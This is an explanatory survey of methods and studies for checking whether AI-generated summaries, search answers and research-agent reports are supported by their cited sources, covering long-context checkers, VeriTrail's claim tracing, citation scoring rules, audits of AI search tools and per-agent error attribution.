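| The claim only | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.17 |
| Five passages found by search | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.25 |
| The annotators' quotations | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 |
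| The whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.39 |
| The whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 |

Without evidence, GPT-4 Turbo did no better than a checker that flagged every claim, which would score 0.17. The search ranked passages by the words they shared with the claim and returned at most 1,280 tokens, or about 1% of an average book. Quotations chosen by people who knew the book helped no more than the search results did, so better search alone would not have solved the problem. The quotations were often short and full of pronouns, so they made little sense to someone who hadn't read the rest of the book.

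Search is especially weak when a claim describes something that never happened. One summary of the novel *Yellowface* said that a dead writer's mother confronts the narrator about a stolen manuscript. She never does, so there is no scene for the search to find. A checker given only the retrieved passages can't distinguish a confrontation that never happened from one the search missed.

### Giving a model the whole source

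Reading the whole book worked best in that test, but Claude 3 Opus was still unreliable, and newer models can read much longer inputs. *LongNovel* (2026) tests checkers on 600 summaries of extracts from Chinese and English novels, each extract about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long. Half of the summaries contain errors. Some errors were made naturally by language models, and others were planted by a model that rewrote a correct summary. The checker reads the extract and the summary, then scores how consistent they are. The table shows balanced accuracy, for which guessing would give 50%.

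| Checker | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 50.0% | 39.2% | 42.0% | 31.0% |

MiniCheck probably scored below 50% because the benchmark counts an unusable reply as a wrong answer. The researchers describe a general decline with length, but DeepSeek-V4 Flash shows none. The two longest settings have only 100 summaries each, so the margins of error are about eight points and GPT-5.2's drop at 100,000 tokens could be due to chance. The figures are also for whole summaries, so a checker can be scored as correct for rejecting a summary without having found the actual error.

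The models sometimes failed to connect a series of actions in the novel to a summary's general description of them. They also wrongly flagged sentences that only used different words or left out minor details. Sometimes a model reported an error and proposed a "correction" identical to the original sentence.

*LongNovel* also tested retrieval at the two longest settings. The software split each summary into short segments, matched each with a part of the novel, and passed the summary only if every segment passed. At 100,000 tokens, this lowered the balanced accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, an older model, from 67% to 50%, while GPT-5.2 stayed about the same at 75%. The researchers suggest errors accumulate over many segments. For example, a checker that wrongly rejects 2% of faithful segments would pass a fully faithful 30-segment summary only 55% of the time.

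Training on the task helped small models. Qwen3 8B rose from 48% to 76% at 100,000 tokens after training on the benchmark's shorter extracts. Some of that gain may come from learning to recognise planted errors, but the model still reached 71% when the only errors in its training set were ones that models had made naturally.

Other tests of long inputs are less direct. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) asked seven leading models about the plots, settings and passage of time in novels, and found that none kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens. Dilmegani's *VELC-Bench* tests whether newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, can find a particular figure in inputs of up to a million tokens and compare it with a claim. This is useful for checking statistics, but the evidence is in one place, so a good score wouldn't show that a model can judge a claim about a whole novel.

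### Tracing a claim back through the notes

Many systems first summarise parts of a long source, then write the final text from those summaries. Summaries, notes and other text that the system writes and later uses as input are its intermediate outputs. VeriTrail uses them to trace the final text back to the source.

It represents the process as a graph. Each node is a piece of text, and an arrow from one node to another means the system used the first as input when writing the second. The source passages have no arrows leading into them, and the final output has none leading out. Each node also has a stage number showing how far along the process it is. In a book summary, for example, the chunks of the book are stage 1, their summaries are stage 2, merged summaries are stage 3 and the final summary is stage 4.

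VeriTrail splits the final output into claims with Claimify and checks each claim separately:

1. It collects the nodes that the system used as direct inputs to the final output, splits them into sentences and gives each sentence an ID.
2. A language model reads the sentences in batches and returns the IDs of those that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false. It also writes a short summary of this evidence. VeriTrail discards any ID that doesn't exist, so the model can't invent a quotation.
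3. A language model judges the claim "Fully Supported", "Not Fully Supported" or "Inconclusive". It reads the evidence summary for intermediate outputs and the full passage for source text. If step 2 found no evidence, the verdict is "Not Fully Supported".
4. VeriTrail moves one step back towards the source and repeats steps 2 and 3.

The verdict determines which nodes it reads next. After "Fully Supported" or "Inconclusive", it follows only the nodes that provided evidence, which quickly narrows the search. After "Not Fully Supported", it goes back to the inputs of every node it has just read, in case it overlooked something. It also keeps any source passages that have already provided evidence, because a later verdict may need to combine them with other text.

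The search ends when there is nothing new to read or when VeriTrail has returned "Not Fully Supported" q times in a row, where q is set by the user. With q = 1, a claim fails as soon as one level of notes doesn't support it, even if the source does. With q = 3, the book summaries have too few levels for the search to stop early, so the final verdict is always based on the book itself.

To find where an error entered, VeriTrail looks for the last "Fully Supported" verdict before the claim failed. Suppose a final report says that the plant replaced its valves in 2025. The section summary used to write the report says the same, but the notes used to write that summary say the replacement is due in 2027. The claim passes against the section summary and fails against the notes, so the error entered when the system wrote the section summary. If the claim never passes and VeriTrail reaches q failures,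 it attributes the error to the final output. If some verdicts were inconclusive and none were supportive, it can't identify a stage.

In Metropolitansky and Larson's example, a final answer said that problems repairing electric vehicle batteries contribute to slow car sales in China. The text it was based on said only that such problems "may also contribute" to slow sales. With q = 2, VeriTrail found no support there or one step further back, so it stopped and attributed the error to the final answer.

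### How well tracing works

Metropolitansky and Larson built two datasets that include every intermediate output. FABLES+ has 734 claims from new summaries of 22 of the FABLES books. About half restated something the original readers had already accepted, and the researchers labelled the rest. DiverseSumm+ has 560 claims from answers to 20 questions about the 1,479 news articles. GraphRAG, the system that wrote the answers, extracts people, organisations and relationships from the articles, groups them, writes a report on each group and answers questions from the reports. Each answer's graph has about 114,000 nodes.

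The news labels are less certain. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was only 0.49 among the five annotators, and 0.68 for claims that none of them had marked as uncertain. Some apparent mistakes by the checkers may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

The table shows the share of unsupported claims that each method caught and the precision of its flags.

| Method | Books: caught | Books: precision | News: caught | News: precision |
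|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | 86.5% | 44.1% | 89.8% | 55.1% |
| VeriTrail, q = 3 | 70.8% | 75.6% | 55.9% | 84.5% |
| Retrieval with GPT-4o | 69.8% | 39.6% | 57.5% | 66.4% |
| MiniCheck 7B, large chunks | 60.4% | 29.9% | 43.3% | 75.3% |
| AlignScore, small chunks | 61.5% | 26.8% | 55.1% | 37.6% |
| INFUSE, selected sentences | 82.3% | 17.0% | 100.0% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole source | 31.2% | 33.7% | 70.1% | 29.4% |
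| GPT-4.1 Mini, whole source | 17.7% | 68.0% | 29.1% | 60.7% |

INFUSE is an entailment checker that adds source sentences one at a time until adding more no longer helps. It caught every unsupported news claim, but only because it flagged almost every claim. Only about 80% of the news articles fit into GPT-4.1 Mini's input.

Of the book claims, 96 were unsupported. With q = 1, VeriTrail caught 83 of them and raised 105 false alarms. With q = 3, it caught 68 and raised 22. The lower setting therefore caught 15 more errors but raised 83 more false alarms, which may be worthwhile if a person will review the flags but not if the system deletes flagged claims automatically. If only 5% of the book claims had been unsupported, instead of about 14%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 21% for q = 1 and 51% for q = 3.

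VeriTrail's advantage on books seems to come more from using a language model to select sentences than from tracing. On a subset of the data, Metropolitansky and Larson kept the tracing but replaced that model with an embedding search. On books, this hybrid's macro F1 was at best 61.5, compared with 69.2 for the full method and 66.6 for ordinary retrieval. On news, the hybrid reached 77.7, compared with 81.2 for the full method and 72.2 for ordinary retrieval, so tracing did help there. Giving the selecting model 320 sentences at a time instead of 40 lowered accuracy on news, which suggests that it missed evidence in longer inputs.

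The comparison between VeriTrail and whole-source checking is out of date. VeriTrail used GPT-4o from August 2024, while the whole-source checkers were Gemini 1.5 Pro, also from 2024, and GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from 2025. The results for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash suggest that whole-source checking has improved since then, but they can't show whether it now matches VeriTrail, because *LongNovel* uses different texts and judges whole summaries rather than individual claims.

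Some of VeriTrail's mistakes could happen with any source. It accepted a claim that a character was eager to see "her husband Harry", although the evidence showed only that she was eager to see Harry. It also rejected a correct claim about Nike's sales in North America because the selected sentence didn't name the region, which appeared in a heading several lines earlier.

When VeriTrail correctly flagged an unsupported claim, it most often traced the error to an intermediate stage. On books, it attributed 47% of these errors to the merged summaries and 32% to the final summary. On news, it attributed 41% to GraphRAG's group reports and 22% to the final answer. Different versions of VeriTrail gave similar distributions, but the researchers did not compare the stages it identified with human judgments, so we don't know how often it identified the right stage.

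### What it costs

Metropolitansky and Larson estimated the average cost of checking one claim.

| Method | Books | News |
|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, Gemini 2.5 Flash, q = 1 | $0.09 | $0.14 |
| VeriTrail, GPT-4o, q = 1 | $0.90 | $1.22 |
| VeriTrail, GPT-4o, q = 3 | $1.20 | $2.12 |
| Retrieval, GPT-4o, 15 chunks | $0.12 | $0.04 |
| Whole source, GPT-4.1 Mini | $0.06 | $0.54 |
| Whole source, Gemini 1.5 Pro | $0.38 | $3.37 |
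| Human annotation | $1.65 | $2.41 |

Checking claims against the whole news collection was expensive because the model had to reread over a million tokens for each claim. VeriTrail avoids most of this rereading by following only the useful branches of the graph. With q = 3, it read 47% of the nodes for an average book claim but only 1% for an average news claim. Using a cheaper model saved more money than lowering q, and VeriTrail with Gemini 2.5 Flash still outperformed the baselines.

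The human figures are not quite comparable. The $2.41 for news covered labels from four annotators, so one person's label cost about $0.60, less than VeriTrail with GPT-4o. But those annotators received only the nine or ten articles most relevant to each question, and 13% of the claims needed evidence from other articles. The $1.65 for books doesn't include the time the annotators had already spent reading the books.

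## What do citation scores measure, and how well do deployed systems do?

When a system cites its sources as it writes, a reader or checker can go straight to the cited page instead of searching the whole source. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two citation scores. Citation recall is the share of statements whose cited pages fully support them, leaving out statements that need no citation. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute support to their statement. A system that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

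### How ALCE scores citations

Liu and colleagues relied on human annotators. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that automates the scoring. A system receives a question, retrieves 100-word passages from a large collection, and writes an answer with up to three citations per sentence. An NLI model then checks the citations.

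Let Cᵢ be the set of passages that sentence sᵢ cites. Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the NLI model classifies the passages in P, joined together, as entailing s, and 0 otherwise. The recall of sentence sᵢ is 1 if it cites at least one passage and φ(Cᵢ, sᵢ) = 1, and 0 otherwise. The answer's citation recall is the average recall of its sentences.

For precision, ALCE tests whether the sentence needs each citation. A citation c is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

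- φ(c, sᵢ) = 0, so c does not support the sentence by itself.
- φ(Cᵢ without c, sᵢ) = 1, so the other citations support the sentence without c.

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The answer's citation precision is the average score of its citations.

For example, suppose the sentence "A third of the plant's 2025 leaks came from worn valves" cites three pages. Page 1 says the plant had nine leaks that year, page 2 says three leaks came from worn valves, and page 3 says when the valves will be replaced. The pages together support the sentence, so its recall is 1.

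| Citation | Does it support the sentence alone? | Do the other two support it? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page 1 | No | No | 1 |
| Page 2 | No | No | 1 |
| Page 3 | No | Yes | 0 |

Precision is 2/3, because page 3 adds nothing.

ALCE doesn't penalise a sentence for citing two pages that each support all of it, since human writers often do this for important claims. But it can be too harsh when pages partly overlap. Suppose page 3 also said that the plant had nine leaks. Removing either page 1 or page 3 alone would leave the sentence supported, so ALCE would count both as irrelevant and precision would fall to 1/3, even though the reader needs one of them. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, all three citations would count, because each supports part of a sentence that no single page fully supports.

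Gao and colleagues compared ALCE with human judgments and found a kappa of 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision. For ChatGPT's answers to ambiguous factual questions, average recall was 74.7% by human judgment and 75.3% by ALCE. When the researchers generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest ALCE recall, recall rose by 8.6 points as measured by ALCE but by only 4.6 points as judged by people.

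A low citation score also doesn't mean that an answer is wrong. In one test, ChatGPT answered the same kind of question from memory, and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. These answers contained nearly as many of the expected facts as answers written from retrieved passages (38% versus 40%), but their citation recall was much lower (27% versus 74%).

### Credit for partial support

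Under ALCE, a citation that supports half of a sentence gets no credit unless other citations support the rest. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) trains models to answer questions about long documents and cite individual sentences or short runs of sentences. It uses a looser scoring rule than ALCE. GPT-4o gives each statement a recall of 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support. For precision, a citation counts as relevant if it supports any key point of the statement, even if other citations make it unnecessary.

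In the TREC 2024 evaluation, Thakur and colleagues assign 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. Precision is the average of these points over citations, and recall is their average over sentences. Because the assessors judged only the first citation of each sentence, the two scores are identical if every sentence has a citation.

They illustrate this with a three-sentence answer. The first sentence is partly supported by its cited passage, the second is fully supported, and the third has no citation. The table applies all three sets of rules to that answer.

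| Rules | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| TREC 2024 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| LongCite, if the third sentence states a new fact | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| LongCite, if the third sentence only links or summarises | 0.83 | 1.00 |

For the sentence about worn valves, LongCite and ALCE both give a recall of 1 and a precision of 2/3. TREC gives 0.5 for both recall and precision, because the assessor reads only page 1 and finds partial support.

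The differences are just as large on real answers. People rated one LongCite model's citation precision at 88.9%, compared with 79.7% from GPT-4o and 39.5% from ALCE. The human raters followed LongCite's definition, so much of the gap comes from the rules rather than mistakes by ALCE's NLI model. The recall scores from GPT-4o and ALCE were much closer, at 62.0% and 59.6%, though people gave 79.6%. Zhang, Bai and colleagues say that GPT-4o was stricter than people because the cited snippets often contained unclear phrases such as "he" or "our method". ALCE also ranked a second LongCite model above this one, while people and GPT-4o ranked it below.

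*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) shows a similar pattern. It gives GPT-3.5 Turbo's citations a precision of 39.5% under ALCE's rules and 72.3% under its own, but recall changes only from 23.7% to 26.1%. Precision figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how precision was defined.

The rules also affect how developers design their systems. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), a participating team's report, describes that year's rules. Each part of an answer could have up to three citations, strongest first, and a part with none scored zero for recall. The team points out that deleting a bad citation can raise precision without changing recall, unless it was the part's only citation.

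### What entailment leaves out

ALCE judges a citation using only the pages cited in the same sentence. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that evaluators also need to see the other pages the system retrieved, the user's question and the rest of the answer.

In their main example, an answer about Newton's first law cites a science fiction film script for the concept of inertia. The script entails the sentence, so the citation gets a full score, even though a physics book or an encyclopedia would be a much better source. Conversely, ALCE gives no credit for citing a page that supports only half of a sentence, even when the system found nothing better and the citation helps the reader more than having none.

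Some sentences don't come from the retrieved pages. A sentence may repeat the user's question, state that the documents contain no answer, or follow from earlier sentences, such as "Therefore, an Oreo without the filling has 21.6 calories." Xu, Qi and colleagues exclude these from the score.

To test the approach, annotators reviewed 1,200 answers by four language models. They decided where each sentence came from, proposed changes to its citations, such as deleting a misleading one or adding a more credible one, and then rated its citations from 1 to 5. They attributed 87% of sentences to the retrieved pages. Their agreement on the ratings was good, with an alpha of 0.77.

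The researchers compared automatic scores with the human ratings on 1,000 of these answers. ALCE's combined score (F1) correlated with the ratings at only 0.22. LongCite's recall reached 0.53, but its precision had almost no correlation (−0.04). CiteEval's own automatic score, in which GPT-4o proposes changes before giving a rating, reached 0.67. This comparison favours CiteEval, because the annotators followed the same guidelines its score is based on. Still, it shows that support alone explains little of what those guidelines count as a good citation.

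CiteEval also excludes sentences whose facts come entirely from the model's memory, on the grounds that no retrieved page could support them. These made up about 3% of the sentences in the study. Excluding them is reasonable when rating how well a system chose among its pages, but an overseer checking whether a report is grounded most needs to see them.

### Choices that change the score

Evaluators must also decide which sentences need a citation. Liu and colleagues require one for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a fact that is obvious to one reader may not be to another. LongCite gives full marks to uncited introductions, transitions and summaries, while CiteEval excludes such sentences from scoring.

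Suppose an answer has ten sentences. Five are uncited linking sentences, and citations support two of the other five. Recall is 20% if the evaluator counts the linking sentences as failures, 40% if the evaluator leaves them out, and 70% if the evaluator gives them full marks.

This choice made a large difference to the LongCite models. When Xu, Qi and colleagues scored only sentences with citations, LongCite-8B got 0.85 out of 1. When they also counted missing citations as failures, it got 0.56, because it left many sentences uncited. GPT-4o's score fell only from 0.95 to 0.90, but it lost first place to Llama 3 70B.

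Evaluators must also choose which sentences a citation covers. Liu and colleagues apply a citation only to the sentence that contains it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. The two rules can score the same text very differently. If a three-sentence paragraph has one citation, at the end, and the cited page supports only the last sentence, the first rule gives a precision of 100%, while the second checks the page against each of the three sentences and passes only one. If the page supports all three sentences, the first rule gives a recall of 33%, while all three pass under the second.

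The evaluator may also judge the cited pages together or one at a time. Onweller and colleagues test each page separately, so a strict judge would find that none of the three pages about the plant supports the sentence about worn valves. That sentence would score 0 out of 3, compared with 2 out of 3 under ALCE.

Dead links and paywalls also affect citation scores. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) could not retrieve about 15% of the pages that systems listed, and excluded them from calculations that needed the text. If 15 of 100 citations lead to unreadable pages and 60 of the other 85 have support, the score is 71% if the evaluator excludes the unreadable pages and 60% if the evaluator counts them as failures. Neither score shows whether those pages supported the claims when the system read them.

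Finally, citation scores depend on how much text each citation covers. A whole web page is more likely to support a claim than one sentence is, but the reader has more to search. In the LongCite tests, GPT-4o's citations averaged 220 tokens and LongCite-8B's averaged 85, which gave GPT-4o an advantage. Citing a long page can also lower the score if the judge reads only the start, because it will reject claims whose evidence comes later.

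### Early audits of AI search tools

The baseline for deployed systems comes from Liu and colleagues, who collected answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. The 1,450 questions included past Google searches, new posts from a Reddit forum and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four annotators judged the answers.

On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Answers that annotators found more useful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suggest this was because some systems copied closely from web pages, which made their citations accurate but brought in irrelevant text.

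Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published a different kind of test in March 2025, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, by Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar. They gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

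This test measures whether a tool can identify where a passage came from, not whether the pages it cites support its own sentences. A tool could fail to trace an excerpt to the right newspaper but still cite accurately when it answers from pages it has already found.

DeepTRACE, published in September 2025, tested search tools and deep research agents, which search, read and take notes over many steps before writing a report. The systems included versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity, You.com, Copilot and Gemini. The software splits each answer into statements and builds two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid records which sources each statement cites. A language model fills in the other grid, recording which sources support each statement. Comparing the grids shows how many citations are accurate, and whether a statement is supported by a source that the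 system listed but didn't cite beside it.

Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. The study also found high rates of statements that no listed source supported, including 74.6% for You.com's research agent and 97.5% for Perplexity's. The Perplexity figure is hard to reconcile with the accuracy range, because at least 40% of Perplexity's citations could be accurate only if the 2.5% of its statements that had support carried at least 40% of its citations.

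Errors by the judge may partly explain these results. The study relied on about 80,000 of its verdicts, but on 100 examples they had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels. The results show that many citations failed the test, but they are weak evidence of exactly how often any one system cites accurately.

### Support fell as agents searched more

*Cited but Not Verified*, a May 2026 paper by researchers at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, tests 14 models in the same research agent. Their software extracts each citation and the sentences it applies to, then checks whether the link works, whether the page is about the right topic, and whether the page supports the facts in those sentences. A language model makes the last two judgments. The table shows seven of the models.

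| Model | Queries with a cited report | Working links | Relevant pages | Factual support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
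| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Most links worked and led to relevant pages, but factual support ranged from 24% to 77%. A reader who only clicks a few links to check that they look right would miss most of these failures. The developers of the leading models have since released newer models.

The low support scores may partly reflect how much of each page the judge saw. The relevance judge received pages cut to 5,000 characters, about 800 words, but the paper gives no limit for the factual support judge. If the same cut applied, a claim based on the end of a long article would fail even if it was accurate. The opening of a page usually makes its topic clear, so relevance scores would stay high while support scores fell, which is what the study found. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand while calibrating it, but report no agreement rate.

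The sample also seems smaller than the 130 queries the paper describes. Success rates such as 83.3%, 93.3% and 16.7% can't come from 130 queries, but all the success rates fit 30.

In a separate experiment with two models, Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that the agent could make.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: factual support | Claude Opus 4.6: factual support |
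|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, even though at every depth at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant. The researchers suggest that the models had too much information to combine and began attaching facts to the wrong sources.

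The scoring rules could also produce a decline like this. An agent that has read more pages may write more sentences that combine them, and these can fail when the judge sees one page at a time. It may also use more details from late in long documents, which a judge would miss if it saw only the beginning. The researchers could test these explanations by having people read the full pages behind a sample of failed citations from short and long searches.

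The paper doesn't report how many citations each figure is based on. If it were 50, the margin of error for a figure near 58% would be about 14 points, so chance could explain much of Claude Opus 4.6's decline after 10 calls. GPT-5.4's decline is too large to explain this way. But GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in the main test, higher than at any limit above two calls in this experiment. The frontier models made 73 to 211 tool calls there, so the number of calls can't be the only cause of the low scores.

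### Google's AI Overviews

In November 2026, news outlets reported that about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, lacked support in the cited pages. The figure comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The researchers entered 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. They used Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, to split the overviews into claims and compare each claim with the text of all the pages its overview cited.

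| Result | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% |
| Support in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% |

The last three groups make up the 11.0%. Every claim passed in 41.9% of the overviews, and fewer than half passed in 2.7%.

The true rate may be lower, because the researchers could not read everything that Google cited. They left out social media and video sites, which made up about 14% of citations. Many of the failed claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the overall rate would fall to about 5.3%.

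Some pages had also changed by the time the researchers collected them, which mattered most for weather forecasts and school closures. A forecast that was accurate when Google displayed it could fail the check a few hours later. In the climate category, which consisted largely of weather searches, 48% of claims passed, compared with 95% in health.

Two annotators reviewed 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each of the five labels, and agreed with 98 after settling their differences. In both errors, Grok had overstated the support. This is good evidence that its verdicts were usually right about the pages it had matched to a claim. But the annotators checked the verdicts against those same pages, so they could have missed evidence in another cited page that Grok had not matched to the claim. Grok also extracted only 83% of the facts in a separate sample of 100 overviews, and nobody checked the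 rest.

### Which figures can be compared

The support rates reported for AI search, 51.5% in 2023 and 89% in 2026, come from studies that measured different things, so they don't establish that support rose.

| Study | What it counts | Evidence for each item | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, recall | Sentences | Pages cited in that sentence, taken together | People | 51.5% |
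| Liu and colleagues, precision | Citations | The cited page, with credit for joint support | People | 74.5% |
| Tow Center | Attempts to identify an article | The original article's details | People | Under 40% correct |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citations | One source at a time | Language model | 40–80% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Pairs of sentence and cited page | One page at a time | Language model | 24–77% |
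| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | Small claims | All pages the overview cites | Language model | 89.0% |

A sentence passes only if all its claims are supported. If each claim independently has an 89% chance of being supported, a sentence with three claims passes only about 70% of the time. In the 2023 study, a factual sentence with no citation also failed automatically, but in the AI Overviews study it could pass if any page cited elsewhere in the overview supported it. AI search may well have improved since 2023, but we can't work out how much from these two figures.

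The 2023 precision of 74.5% is more comparable to DeepTRACE's citation accuracy and to factual support in *Cited but Not Verified*, because all three count citations rather than sentences or claims. They still differ in how they treat joint support and unreadable pages, and only the 2023 figure comes from human judges. The questions also changed from everyday searches to research tasks that need many sources. Because of these differences, a lower figure in 2026 is not evidence that citations have become worse.

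Comparisons within one study are safer because every system is tested with the same questions, rules and judge. The gap between 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 39% for GPT-5 Mini is probably too large to come from sampling error alone. But if one model cites longer documents, or writes more sentences that combine information from several pages, the judge may wrongly reject more of its citations. To measure the real gap, people would need to check a sample of both models' citations against the full pages.

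## Where do errors enter a research agent's report?

Citation scores measure how often the sentences in a report lack support, but not where the errors came from. Most deep research agents consist of several language models that pass text to one another, and any of them could have invented a claim or lost its citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces mistakes in three systems back to the model that made them. The systems were Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, in that order the top three open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a widely used set of research tasks.

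### From web page to report

Each model in such a system is an agent with its own job. A searcher fetches web pages and reduces them to extracts or short summaries. A researcher reads these and writes notes with citations. An orchestrator assigns the research tasks, collects the notes and assembles the final report. AI-Q also has a planner that outlines the report, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts the chapters before the orchestrator edits them.

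The orchestrator works mainly from notes and summaries, so two or three models may have reworded a fact by the time it reaches the report. Citations have to be carried through the same steps. AI-Q's notes contain numbered markers that point to web addresses. MS-Agent's agents cite each other's notes by ID code, and the orchestrator is supposed to replace the codes with web addresses, but some codes end up in the final report, where they mean nothing to the reader. TrajectoryKit's researcher agents put no citation markers in their text.

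AI-Q uses GPT-5.2 as orchestrator and a small open-weight model, Nemotron Nano 30B, as researcher. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 as orchestrator, GPT-5 Mini as reporter and researcher, and GPT-5 Nano as searcher. TrajectoryKit uses the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b for everything.

### Testing one agent at a time

Hirsch and colleagues compare each sentence an agent writes with the text that agent received, not with the original web pages. The test assumes that this text was accurate, so it doesn't blame an agent for a mistake it inherited. GPT-5 Mini makes the judgments, in five steps:

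1. It copies out every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. Software confirms that the passages appear there word for word, and a second prompt confirms that together they support the sentence. If they support only part of it, or none, the verdict is "hallucination".
2. It works out which citations belong to each passage, since a citation may come later in the paragraph.
3. It drops the passages that have no citation and checks whether the rest still support the sentence. If they don't, the verdict is "uncited input reliance".
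4. It works out which citations belong to the sentence itself. If there are none, the verdict is "uncited output".
5. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence, then checks for support once more. If the support is gone, the verdict is "insufficient citations". Otherwise the sentence passes.

Suppose an orchestrator receives three notes about the leaking plant. The first says that the plant had nine leaks in 2025 and cites page 1. The second says that worn valves caused three of those leaks and cites page 2. The third says that the plant will replace the valves in 2027 and cites nothing.

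| Sentence in the report | Pages cited | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the 2025 leaks came from worn valves. | 1 and 2 | No mistake |
| A third of the 2025 leaks came from worn valves. | 1 | Insufficient citations |
| A third of the 2025 leaks came from worn valves. | None | Uncited output |
| The plant will replace the valves in 2027. | 2 | Uncited input reliance |
| The plant replaced the valves in 2025. | 2 | Hallucination |

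Step 5 can be too strict. If the first note cited both page 1 and page 4 for the nine leaks, and the report cited only pages 1 and 2, the test would drop that note and fail the sentence, even though page 1 alone is enough. The support check can also be too lenient, because its prompt defines full support as covering "most information in the statement".

For extracts copied word for word from a page, the test checks only whether the page supports the extract, since taking a passage out of context can change its meaning.

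### Error rates by agent

Hirsch and colleagues ran the three systems on 20 queries and tested up to ten sentences per agent for each query. The table shows the share of sampled items with a mistake.

| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner | 22.0% | none | none |
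| Reporter | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's search summaries, which combine up to three pages, were much worse than the single-page summaries in the other two systems. A commercial search service writes AI-Q's summaries, though, so the number of pages may not be the only reason.

The kind of mistake also varied by role. Hallucinations made up 79% of the mistakes by AI-Q's researcher but only 31% of those by its orchestrator. In MS-Agent they made up 92% for the researcher, 78% for the reporter and none for the orchestrator. In both systems the orchestrator runs on the strongest model, which may be why a smaller share of its mistakes are hallucinations. TrajectoryKit fits this explanation, since it uses one small model throughout and most of its mistakes at every stage are hallucinations.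 Hirsch and colleagues did not swap the models between roles, so they can't separate the effect of the model from that of the role.

### Tracing a bad sentence back

Many of these mistakes never reach the reader, because the report leaves out much of what the agents write. To find the ones that do, Hirsch and colleagues checked each sentence of the final report against the web pages it cites, then traced every sentence that failed.

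The trace starts with the agent that wrote the final text. If the sentence fails the five-step test, the trace attributes the error to that agent and stops. If the sentence passes, the trace finds the agent that wrote each supporting passage and repeats the test on those passages. It continues until it finds a mistake or reaches an original web page. VeriTrail also works backwards through a system's notes, but it doesn't check citations.

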